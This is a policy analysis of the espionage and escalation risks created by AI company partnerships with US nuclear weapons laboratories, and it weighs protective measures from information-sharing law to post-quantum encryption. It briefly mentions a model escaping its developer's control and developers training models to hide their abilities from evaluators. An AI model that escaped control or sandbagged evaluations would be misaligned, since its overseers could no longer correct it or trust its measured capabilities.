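Foreign intelligence services certainly have reason to steal from a system that holds both AI secrets and nuclear work. There is no public case of one entering such a system, though the laboratories' civilian projects could create them. An intrusion would probably be detected eventually, but it may take so long that nobody feels any urgency. In the SolarWinds intrusion, the Russians were inside American networks for months before anyone noticed.

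Officials would reach the conclusion in step 4 only if they mistook a commercial thief for a nuclear spy and then mistook the supposed spy for a saboteur. AI partnerships could make the first mistake more likely by putting commercial and nuclear information in one place, but the second was possible long before any AI company worked with the laboratories.

### Why spying can look like preparation for an attack

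Ben Buchanan, one of the witnesses at the July 2026 hearing, wrote a book about the second mistake, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). It applies to cybersecurity an old idea from international relations, the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. A Lawfare review breaks the argument into three parts. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack has to enter the other side's networks in advance. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to enter them, to learn what attacks are coming. And each state sees intrusions into its networks as threatening, whatever it thinks of its own intrusions elsewhere.

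Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examined how this could happen between the United States and China in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). Unlike a missile, which can be built and tested at home, a serious cyberattack usually depends on long study of a particular network from the inside. Armed forces call this work "operational preparation of the environment". Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, for example, the attackers spent a long time learning how the power companies' systems worked. There is some evidence that they began by spying and decided on an attack later. If so, a defender who found them early could have correctly identified them as spies and still failed to foresee the attack.

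Defenders can look for clues that an intruder is planning an attack rather than spying. An intruder in the controls of a power station probably wants to disrupt it, since there is little to steal there. A sudden increase in messages between the malicious code and its operators might mean that an attack is close. But spies also send more messages when they find something interesting, and some attacks come without this warning.

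During a crisis, defenders search their networks more thoroughly, so they are more likely to find an intruder who has been there for years. An AI theft that began in a quiet year could be discovered in the week that American and Chinese ships collide near Taiwan, and officials might think the two events were connected.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, how officials judge an intrusion is likely to depend on how far they trust the intruding country, how critical the network is, and how threatening they find intrusions in general. If China or Russia broke into a weapons laboratory, the first two factors would make officials more alarmed, because they have little trust in either country and the network is critical. But an AI company's presence gives officials a less alarming explanation. Before 2025, a foreign spy on Venado could only have been after the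 laboratory's own work, but now the spy might be after o3 instead.

### A worked example

How much officials should worry about an intrusion depends on how often harmless and dangerous intruders do the same thing. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 5 percent of intrusions into a partnership's systems are nuclear reconnaissance and the rest are commercial theft. Suppose 80 percent of the nuclear spies open files related to nuclear work, which raises an alarm. Only 1 percent of the commercial thieves open such files if the systems are well separated, but 20 percent do if AI and nuclear-related files share the same storage.

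| Out of 1,000 intrusions | Separate systems | Mixed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear spies who raise the alarm (of 50) | 40 | 40 |
| Commercial thieves who raise the alarm (of 950) | 9.5 | 190 |
| All alarms | 49.5 (about 5%) | 230 (23%) |
| Share of alarms caused by nuclear spies | 81% | 17% |

The last row is the share of alarms set off by nuclear spies, which is 40 ÷ 49.5 with separate systems and 40 ÷ 230 with mixed ones. Nuclear spies set off 40 alarms in both cases, but mixing the systems more than quadruples the total number of alarms, so each alarm is much weaker evidence of nuclear spying.

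A little mixing is enough to have this effect. If 5 percent of commercial thieves opened nuclear-related files instead of 1 percent, there would be 87.5 alarms, and fewer than half would come from nuclear spies.

Whether this makes escalation more likely depends on whether officials adjust. If they treat every alarm as nuclear reconnaissance, they will be wrong about 10 times per 1,000 intrusions when systems are separate and 190 times when they are mixed, which supports Wentz's argument. If they know the systems are mixed, they should be calmer about any single alarm, but they may then ignore a real nuclear spy. Wentz does not discuss this second danger, which seems at least as likely in peacetime, when a busy security team has many false alarms to clear.

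Investigators can recover some of the lost certainty with a further check, such as whether the intruder searched for weapons terms. If 90 percent of the nuclear spies who raised the alarm had searched for such terms and 10 percent of the thieves had, 36 spies and 19 thieves would remain on the mixed systems, and 65 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. The check requires good logs, which six agencies lacked after SolarWinds, and there may not be time for it in a crisis.

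Even if an alarm correctly detected an intruder, that intruder would only be a spy. Reading a report on aging plutonium gives a spy secret information but does not stop a missile from launching.

### Laboratories and command systems

James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, has written two of the main works on how a conflict could escalate in this way. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) examines the satellites, radars and communication links that a country uses to detect an attack and give orders to its forces. Many of them serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which Acton calls entanglement. An enemy that attacked an early-warning satellite to help win a conventional battle would also make it harder for the United States to detect a nuclear strike.

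Wentz also writes of "entangling" AI companies with the laboratories, but that situation is quite different because a weapons laboratory does not watch for missiles or order their launch.

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. It could mistake spying for an attack. Malicious code intended for a conventional system could accidentally spread to a nuclear one. The state could also blame the wrong country, because several rivals may be trying to get into the same systems at once.

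The United States has blamed the wrong party before. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Misreadings are most dangerous when a country fears losing its weapons before it can use them. China and Russia fear this more than the United States does, so American spying on their command systems may be riskier than their spying on American ones. But Acton thinks even a confident United States could misread an intrusion into its early-warning system as preparation for a nuclear attack and respond with nuclear threats.

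Very little of this pressure exists at a laboratory. If an intruder damages the files for a warhead due in 2032, every missile on alert today will still work. Officials can spend months finding out who did it, as they did after SolarWinds, and Acton notes that attribution usually improves with time. Acton's 2020 article covers only interference with nuclear forces and the systems that command and inform them, and Acton judges that other escalation risks from hacking are probably less serious.

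The laboratories still have some connections to the deployed forces. NNSA officials told GAO, for a separate review, that current weapons generally contain little information technology that is at risk, because they are old. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. An intruder in the system where engineers design those weapons could look for flaws to exploit later or try to introduce new ones. Acton mentions the supply chain for components as a possible route into nuclear systems.

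The AI tools for nuclear command and control that CSIS mentions at Sandia are also relevant. If those tools go into service, a spy with access to their code would be much more worrying than one who had read old test reports. If a frontier developer joined this work, the laboratory would have an especially good reason to keep the project separate from its other AI systems.

U.S. nuclear policy makes a similar distinction. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Acton cites, said the United States might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. It did not name the laboratories, though its list was not meant to be complete. The Biden administration's 2022 review referred more generally to a narrow range of high-consequence, non-nuclear strategic attacks. Neither review threatened a nuclear response to espionage, and copying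 model weights at Los Alamos would fall far short of either description.

### Evidence that states hold back

Research on cyber conflict gives further reasons to doubt the escalation argument. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran survey experiments comparing reactions to cyber and physical attacks that caused the same harm. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of the same subject, reports that they found people less likely to support retaliation for the cyber attacks. The reason is unclear, since cyber and conventional terrorism seem to have similar psychological effects.

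People also seem reluctant to escalate when they have other choices. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political-science blog, reported on a crisis game and a related survey of 800 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations. However, a president could still hear a case for retaliation if only a few advisers shared the view of that 18 percent.

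A survey by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave bears more directly on Wentz's expectation that the nature of the target matters. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, the survey found that support for retaliation depended less on the target (for example, a business, a hospital or the military) than on the fact of the attack. Support for harsher measures rose gradually with the attack's severity, with no clear threshold. A nuclear-weapons laboratory might be an exception, and the public may think about it differently from officials who know what it does.

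Experiments with nuclear scenarios are rarer. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game with 580 players in which some teams had weaknesses in their nuclear command systems or ways to attack the other side's. Fear of their own weaknesses did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident that they could disable the enemy's systems and so attacked its forces more aggressively. Weaknesses also encouraged some players to give subordinates or machines more authority to launch, a danger Acton had described. Since fear of an intrusion into the command system did not make players strike first, fear of an intrusion at a laboratory seems even less likely to lead to a first strike.

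Erica and Shawn Lonergan have offered an explanation for this restraint. In a 2019 article, they argued that governments would rarely answer a cyber operation with physical force, because most cyber operations cannot do enough harm to justify it (Borghard and Lonergan 2019; Erica Lonergan then published as Erica Borghard). In their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, they added that secrecy gives both sides time to calm down. A government that can plausibly deny an operation does not have to defend it in public, and its victim is under less pressure to respond. A government that is getting good intelligence from a network also has a reason not to damage it.

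The Lonergans make an exception for threats to nuclear command, control and communications, where they think a misunderstanding could have very serious consequences. Acton disagrees with them about how dangerous cyber operations are in general, but he also worries about these systems.

Carly Beckerman goes further and criticizes the idea of a cybersecurity dilemma itself. Beckerman calls for an end to "catastrophism" and considers this kind of escalation highly unlikely because it would go against the logic that guides most states' security policies. This does not fully answer Buchanan, because a government can misjudge an intrusion and still act sensibly on what it believes.

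Critics can reply that victims mostly showed this restraint when they recognized the intrusion as spying. The White House called SolarWinds an espionage campaign and punished it as one. If AI partnerships make it harder to tell what an intruder wants, past restraint is less reassuring about the future.

The SolarWinds record is better evidence than this reply suggests. The White House noted that the Russians could have used their access to "spy on or potentially disrupt" thousands of computers, so American officials knew that an attack was possible. They still judged the operation by what the Russians had done and treated it as espionage. At the NNSA, they would have had at least some reason to fear something worse than espionage.

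A bigger gap in the evidence is that no two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength have used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points this out and concludes that research gives no basis for confidence that such operations would be harmless. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that cyber operations can relieve tension in peacetime by giving states a nonviolent way to compete, but can make an acute crisis more dangerous. On this view, a theft from a laboratory that might lead to sanctions in peacetime could lead to a much more serious confrontation during a crisis.

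### Whether the nuclear connection deters anyone

Wentz hopes that fear of a harsh response will deter some thieves from targeting the laboratories, but the past gives them little reason to expect one. Russia breached the NNSA and received much the same punishment it might have received for breaching the Treasury and State departments alone.

A stronger threat would have to make up for the low chance that the United States identifies a thief and acts. If a stolen model is worth $500 million to a foreign government and the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the punishment has to cost that government more than $5 billion to outweigh the gain. Threatening a larger punishment works only if the thief believes the threat, and mixed systems make it less believable. In the example above, 83 percent of the alarms came from commercial thieves. American officials who knew this would hesitate to treat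 every alarm as an attack on the deterrent, and a foreign intelligence service could expect them to hesitate.

A 2015 agreement may have done more to reduce Chinese hacking than fear of nuclear consequences did. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for the benefit of their companies. Acton cites a 2018 U.S. counterintelligence assessment that found less Chinese hacking than before the agreement, with most of the remaining activity aimed at defense contractors and technology and communications firms. He concludes that China largely stopped hacking for commercial gain. The remaining targets show why such an agreement would not settle the problem for AI. A model that can design a drug or find a software flaw has both commercial and military value, so a government could claim that stealing it was ordinary intelligence work.

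Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected that if a state came close to dominating others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive. The prospect of sabotage is supposed to discourage any state from racing for control.

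An intruder in an AI system might also intend to sabotage it. Sabotaging a training run requires access in advance, so early on a saboteur would look much like someone stealing the weights. If the training run were on a weapons laboratory's supercomputer, American officials would have to work out whether the intruder wanted to copy the model, ruin it, study nuclear weapons or damage them. A rival that intended only a limited act against an AI project might appear to have attacked the nuclear complex.

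Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to make such misunderstandings less likely, partly by building data centers away from cities so that an attack on one would not kill many civilians. The same reasoning would favor keeping advanced AI training away from nuclear-weapons work. Housing a model in a nuclear laboratory would make a misunderstanding about it more dangerous, although someone could argue that this danger would protect the model by making rivals afraid to attack it there.

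For now the problem is mostly hypothetical, because a rival that destroyed the copy of o3 on Venado would not stop OpenAI from training its next model elsewhere. The problem would become more realistic if the laboratories used their supercomputers to train their own frontier-class models, as Los Alamos has proposed.

Threats of sabotage are also hard to make credible. A state can test a missile in public to show that it works, but War on the Rocks, a defense policy site, points out that revealing a cyber capability can lead the target to fix the flaw behind it. A rival that proved it could stop an American training run might therefore lose the ability to do so. If it kept its access secret, American officials might not discover it until a crisis.

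A direct line between governments could help at that point. In 2020 Buchanan and Cunningham listed the lack of a U.S.–China mechanism for cyber crises as one factor that made a misunderstanding more likely. Axios reported that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. A model that escapes its developer's control would be an obvious reason to use that channel. A break-in by human spies at a laboratory that happens to host a model is less clearly an "AI incident", though officials on both sides could choose to discuss it there.

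To reassure Washington, Beijing might have to admit that its spies were in the laboratory and explain that they wanted only the model weights. Governments rarely admit to spying, and an admission would help American investigators find whatever access remained. Washington would also have trouble believing the explanation, because a government preparing an attack would have good reason to say the same thing.

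## Proposals to protect the partnerships

Diplomacy of that kind starts only after someone has found an intruder, while most proposals for protecting the partnerships aim to keep intruders out, catch them sooner or leave them less to take. Wentz, writing for CSIS, asks lawmakers to renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, and build security into the American Science Cloud. Congress and the White House have since acted on AI security, but their measures mostly concern the Pentagon or the general public.

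### Renewing the information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015), which is separate from the federal agency CISA, protects companies from legal liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). For example, a cloud provider that sees a thief using a stolen API key could tell other companies the address of the server the thief is using, so they can search their own logs for it. Without the law, the provider's lawyers might worry that a customer would sue over the disclosure, or that regular exchanges between competitors would look like collusion.

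Sharing warnings about intrusions mainly helps later victims, and only if the warning reaches them before the intruder does. In the SharePoint attacks, a warning probably would have come too late for the Energy Department, because attackers entered its systems on July 18, 2025, the day Eye Security noticed the mass attacks. Warnings would have had more time to work against Silk Typhoon, which spent months using keys from one company to enter others.

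The law expired at the end of September 2025, as Wentz had feared. Congress has since revived it with short extensions attached to spending bills. The latest runs out on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8 the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government through March 19 and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

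Members of both parties and the Trump administration support a longer renewal. Business groups wanted Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants the renewal to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech, an issue largely unrelated to sharing data about cyber threats. Democrats take over the committee in January. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead it, co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

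Wentz expected a lapse to make it harder for the government to see threats. But Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That could matter for AI companies, since some are newer to this than banks and utilities.

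Daniel also said that the agency CISA was sending fewer alerts because it had less money and staff, a problem that renewing the law would not fix. He favored a medium-term renewal while Congress updates the law for AI, for example by adding distillation attacks to its definitions. The law was written with malicious code in mind and does not clearly cover a list of fraudulent accounts that send ordinary-looking questions, though Daniel thought the existing wording could cover much of what AI companies need to share. A separate bipartisan bill, described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work on countering distillation attacks.

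### AI companies as critical infrastructure

CSIS wants the government to formally designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they get federal threat intelligence and rapid help after an incident. The term covers systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, information technology and defense manufacturing, and assigns a federal agency to work with each.

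Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would mostly affect detection and response. An AI company might be warned that a foreign service was targeting its administrators, and it would know which agency to call after a break-in. But the arrangement is largely voluntary. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach, and a designation alone would not have required it to. A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring companies in critical sectors to report major incidents within 72 hours. That requirement would probably help the laboratories more than the designation itself.

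Some frontier developers arguably belong to the information technology sector already, especially Google, which also runs a large cloud service. A new designation might bring them more attention but few new legal powers. The definition also fits theft badly because it concerns the loss of a system, and a company whose weights have been stolen still has its own copy and can keep serving customers. A designation limited to frontier developers would also miss the start-up that cleans a laboratory's data and holds a key to its storage.

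The government chose a different approach in 2026. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes a June 2 order providing for voluntary coordination with AI developers, better federal cybersecurity and more enforcement against AI-enabled crime. The summary does not list a critical-infrastructure designation among the order's measures.

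### Access to the science cloud

For the American Science Cloud, CSIS proposes "rigorous approval and identity verification" before anyone can use data from the laboratories. The most sensitive information would stay at the laboratories, limiting what an intruder who got past those checks could reach.

Approving members keeps out front companies that apply in order to spy. Checking identity at each login makes a stolen password less useful, particularly if the user also needs a physical security key. Neither measure gives much protection against a stolen API key, because a program uses it with no person present to verify. The cloud's operators would have to limit what each API key can access and replace the keys often. If all these measures fail, keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories still helps, because an intruder in the shared cloud would not find it there. But the intruder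 could combine less sensitive files, as in the case of the aging seal at Livermore.

Strict approval would take a lot of staff time for a program as large as Genesis. If each of its 369 institutions has 20 researchers who need access, and each check takes three hours, checking all 7,380 people would take about 22,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 people. Delay may be the bigger problem. If approval takes two months, a student hired for a three-month summer project has one month left to do it. The department could reduce both the work and the delay by basing each check on how sensitive the requested data is. Researchers would need only an account to see published climate data, but a full review to see unpublished data on reactor materials.

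The Genesis Mission's executive order adopted part of this proposal by requiring vetting and access rules for outside collaborators, but it left the details to the department.

### Penalties for mishandling classified information

Some AI companies already have legal duties to protect nuclear secrets. Section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Department fine its contractors, and their subcontractors and suppliers, for violating rules on classified information. As of July 15, 2026, eCFR's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2005), Part 824 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, sets a maximum fine of $187,668 per violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

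| Severity | Kind of violation | Base penalty per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Actual harm to national security, or a high potential for it | $187,668 | $5.63 million |
| II | Serious carelessness that could lead to such harm | $93,834 | $2.82 million |
| III | Less serious, but more than minor | $18,767 | $563,000 |

The department normally proposes a fine for the least serious violations only when a contractor has failed to correct a similar problem before. It may reduce the base penalty by up to half if the contractor finds and promptly reports the violation, and by up to another half if the contractor corrects it thoroughly. A contractor that does both well may pay nothing. The discounts make sense because the department might otherwise never learn of a mistake, such as an engineer's use of an unapproved laptop.

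Whether Part 824 applies to an AI company depends on its agreements and the information it handles. OpenAI's cleared staff work with Los Alamos on a classified machine. If the company's agreement with the laboratory counts as a contract or subcontract under the rule, which seems likely, OpenAI could be fined if those staff mishandle classified information. Part 824 does not allow penalties against individual employees.

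A company that provides only an unclassified chatbot is a harder case. If a Livermore engineer pasted a classified paragraph into it, the laboratory's contractor would be the obvious one to penalize. The AI company might have broken no rule, since it could not have known that the paragraph was classified. But even if a company covered by Part 824 has broken no rule, the energy secretary can order it to fix something that puts classified information at risk, and can fine it if it disobeys. The secretary could use this power to make the AI company delete the paragraph from its logs. The power might be harder to use against a company that sold the laboratory an ordinary subscription through a reseller, because the company could argue that it had no agreement with the department or its contractors.

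The largest gap in Part 824 is that it does not cover unclassified information. If a spy copied a year of Livermore's ordinary prompts from a supplier's server, the rule would apply only if some of the prompts were classified, individually or as a collection. Another regulation protects a narrow category called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which includes some security plans for nuclear sites but would not normally include staff lists or information about late rubber deliveries. Part 824 also does not cover model weights unless they contain classified information. It would not apply to the theft of o3 from OpenAI, but it probably would apply to the theft of a model that Los Alamos had trained on its nuclear test records.

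The fines are small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A frontier developer would probably worry more about losing its staff's clearances or its government contracts.

### The White House's undisclosed framework

The June 2 order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for releasing such models.

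*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes an August 4 meeting at which more than ten American companies reviewed the framework. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would give the government and selected "trusted partners" up to 30 days of early access. The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download. The White House shared the details only with the companies that took part. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the White House still had not published the framework.

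Early access to a new model could help the laboratories indirectly by giving their software suppliers perhaps a month to fix flaws the model finds before attackers get the same model. This would not necessarily make the AI company harder to steal from, and the public does not know whether the framework includes rules for guarding weights. Early access may also add some risk, because more people can use a model when its secrets are most valuable. The risk is small if the partners send questions to the company's servers, and much larger if they receive copies of the weights.

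In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British government testers until U.S. systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The delay would mean fewer people had early access, but it would give British specialists less time to find problems.

The order states that it may not be read as creating a licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies still could not realistically refuse once the White House judged a model to be a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked for clear, public criteria. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise train a model to hide its abilities. The case for keeping the companies' general duties secret seems weaker, and publishing them would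 let a laboratory check whether its supplier had accepted any.

### Defense laws and the gap at the Energy Department

Congress has been more open about its requirements for the Pentagon's suppliers. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires a framework for the physical and cyber security of AI that the Defense Department buys. The department must add the framework to its contract rules and contractor certification program, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. This would cover companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the military. Section 6601 of the same act directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare.

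Section 1513 could protect the weapons laboratories as a side effect. If OpenAI secured its weights to satisfy the Pentagon, the model it supplied to Los Alamos would be better protected too. But Anthropic is barred from military contracts, so the Pentagon's contract rules give it no direct reason to comply. The section also does not apply to the Energy Department's purchases, and that department has no obvious public equivalent. Until the department has the AI framework that its inspector general called for, much of a laboratory's protection depends on what its contractor writes into each agreement with an AI company.

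Other bills concern reporting. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. Such requirements can be broad. Under one Senate bill, S. 4656 (text on govinfo), reportable incidents include any for which the defense secretary decides that "timely notice is necessary to protect national security".

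On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Section 234 of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would start a pilot program of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such tools search an organization's storage for sensitive data and check who can open it. They could help a laboratory find nuclear-adjacent files in a folder it shares with an AI company, the mixing that Wentz warns about. The pilot is in the bill's Defense Department provisions, so the weapons laboratories would have to buy or build their own tools.

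### Encryption for secrets that last decades

Access controls do not protect data from a spy who records it in transit. Encryption makes the recording unreadable, but the spy could store it and read it later if a future quantum computer breaks the methods that many systems use to agree on a secret key. The defense is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

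The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test of how urgently an organization needs to switch encryption. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the switch will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose that switching to new encryption takes 5 years and that the old encryption stays secure for another 15. A weapon component's design might have to stay secret for 30 years, so a file sent today under the old encryption would become readable in 2041 but should stay secret until 2056. Model weights lose their value much faster. If a model is worth stealing for only two years, even weights sent just before the switch ends in 2031 would be worthless by 2033, years before anyone could read them. Slow progress on encryption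 therefore endangers nuclear secrets much more than AI companies' secrets. Switching also would not protect traffic that spies have already recorded.

Some kinds of cryptography are more urgent to replace than others. Digital signatures, which show that a software update comes from its supplier, need to be replaced before anyone can break them, but a spy gains nothing by recording old signatures. Signatures matter to a laboratory that imports AI models because a forged one could make a tampered package look genuine.

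The government has been slow to prepare. GAO checked whether 24 agencies had kept an inventory of systems with vulnerable encryption, estimated the cost of replacing it, and tested the new methods. Only one agency had fully done even one of these, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Most inventories left out some of the most important systems, partly because agencies lacked experts and automated tools. An agency cannot replace old encryption if it does not know where it uses it. The Energy Department's auditors found the same problem with the department's critical software.

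GAO published these findings in October 2026, but the audit ended in September 2025. Some agencies may have improved since then, because in June 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to prepare plans by the end of October, starting with their most critical systems. GAO based its review on the budget office's earlier instructions, which excluded national security systems, so the findings are better evidence about the laboratories' office networks than about classified systems such as the NNSA's cloud.

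In December 2026 the NSA called for a faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Some experts think a quantum computer able to break current encryption could exist as soon as the 2030s, though FedScoop describes that as unlikely. For files that must stay secret until the 2050s, the switch is urgent even if the computer arrives a decade later.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Risk it reduces | What it misses | Main cost |
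|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing CISA 2015 | An intruder repeats an attack on new victims | The first victim | Little money, some loss of privacy |
| Critical-infrastructure status | AI companies get warnings and help too late | Small suppliers with laboratory keys | Reporting work, more demand on federal responders |
| Science cloud controls | A thief enters as a partner and finds sensitive data | Harmless files that reveal more together | Less openness, slower research |
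| Part 824 penalties | Contractors and suppliers mishandle secrets | Unclassified information | Inspections and legal work |
| Early testing of models | A new model helps attackers before defenders can prepare | The AI company's own defenses | Up to 30 days' delay |
| Pentagon rules for AI suppliers | Thieves steal or alter models | Suppliers with no Pentagon contract | Spending on compliance |
| Post-quantum encryption | Spies read recorded traffic later | Data stolen from a server, traffic already recorded | Replacing old equipment and software |

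Renewing CISA 2015 is the easiest proposal to justify because it costs little and its main opponent objects to something other than the law itself, though it would make only a modest difference. Post-quantum encryption costs much more, but delaying it does permanent damage because the laboratories can't take back encrypted traffic that an adversary has already recorded and may later decrypt. It should come first on links that carry weapon designs and can wait on links whose information won't stay sensitive for long.

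None of these measures adequately protects a laboratory's unclassified prompts in an AI company's logs. A company that reached RAND's higher security levels would protect its model weights, but not necessarily those logs. A cheaper step is to delete the text sooner. If Livermore's staff sent 5 million prompts a year and the company deleted each one after 30 days, an intruder would find about 410,000 at any one time instead of a year's worth. An intruder who went undetected for a year could still collect them all, but would have to return repeatedly, giving defenders more chances to notice.

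Deleting old prompts could hinder investigators, who may need them to trace a leak. The laboratory could keep its own copy of the logs on a closed network while the AI company deletes its copy. This would require a clause in their next contract and a way to check that the company complies, but no new law.
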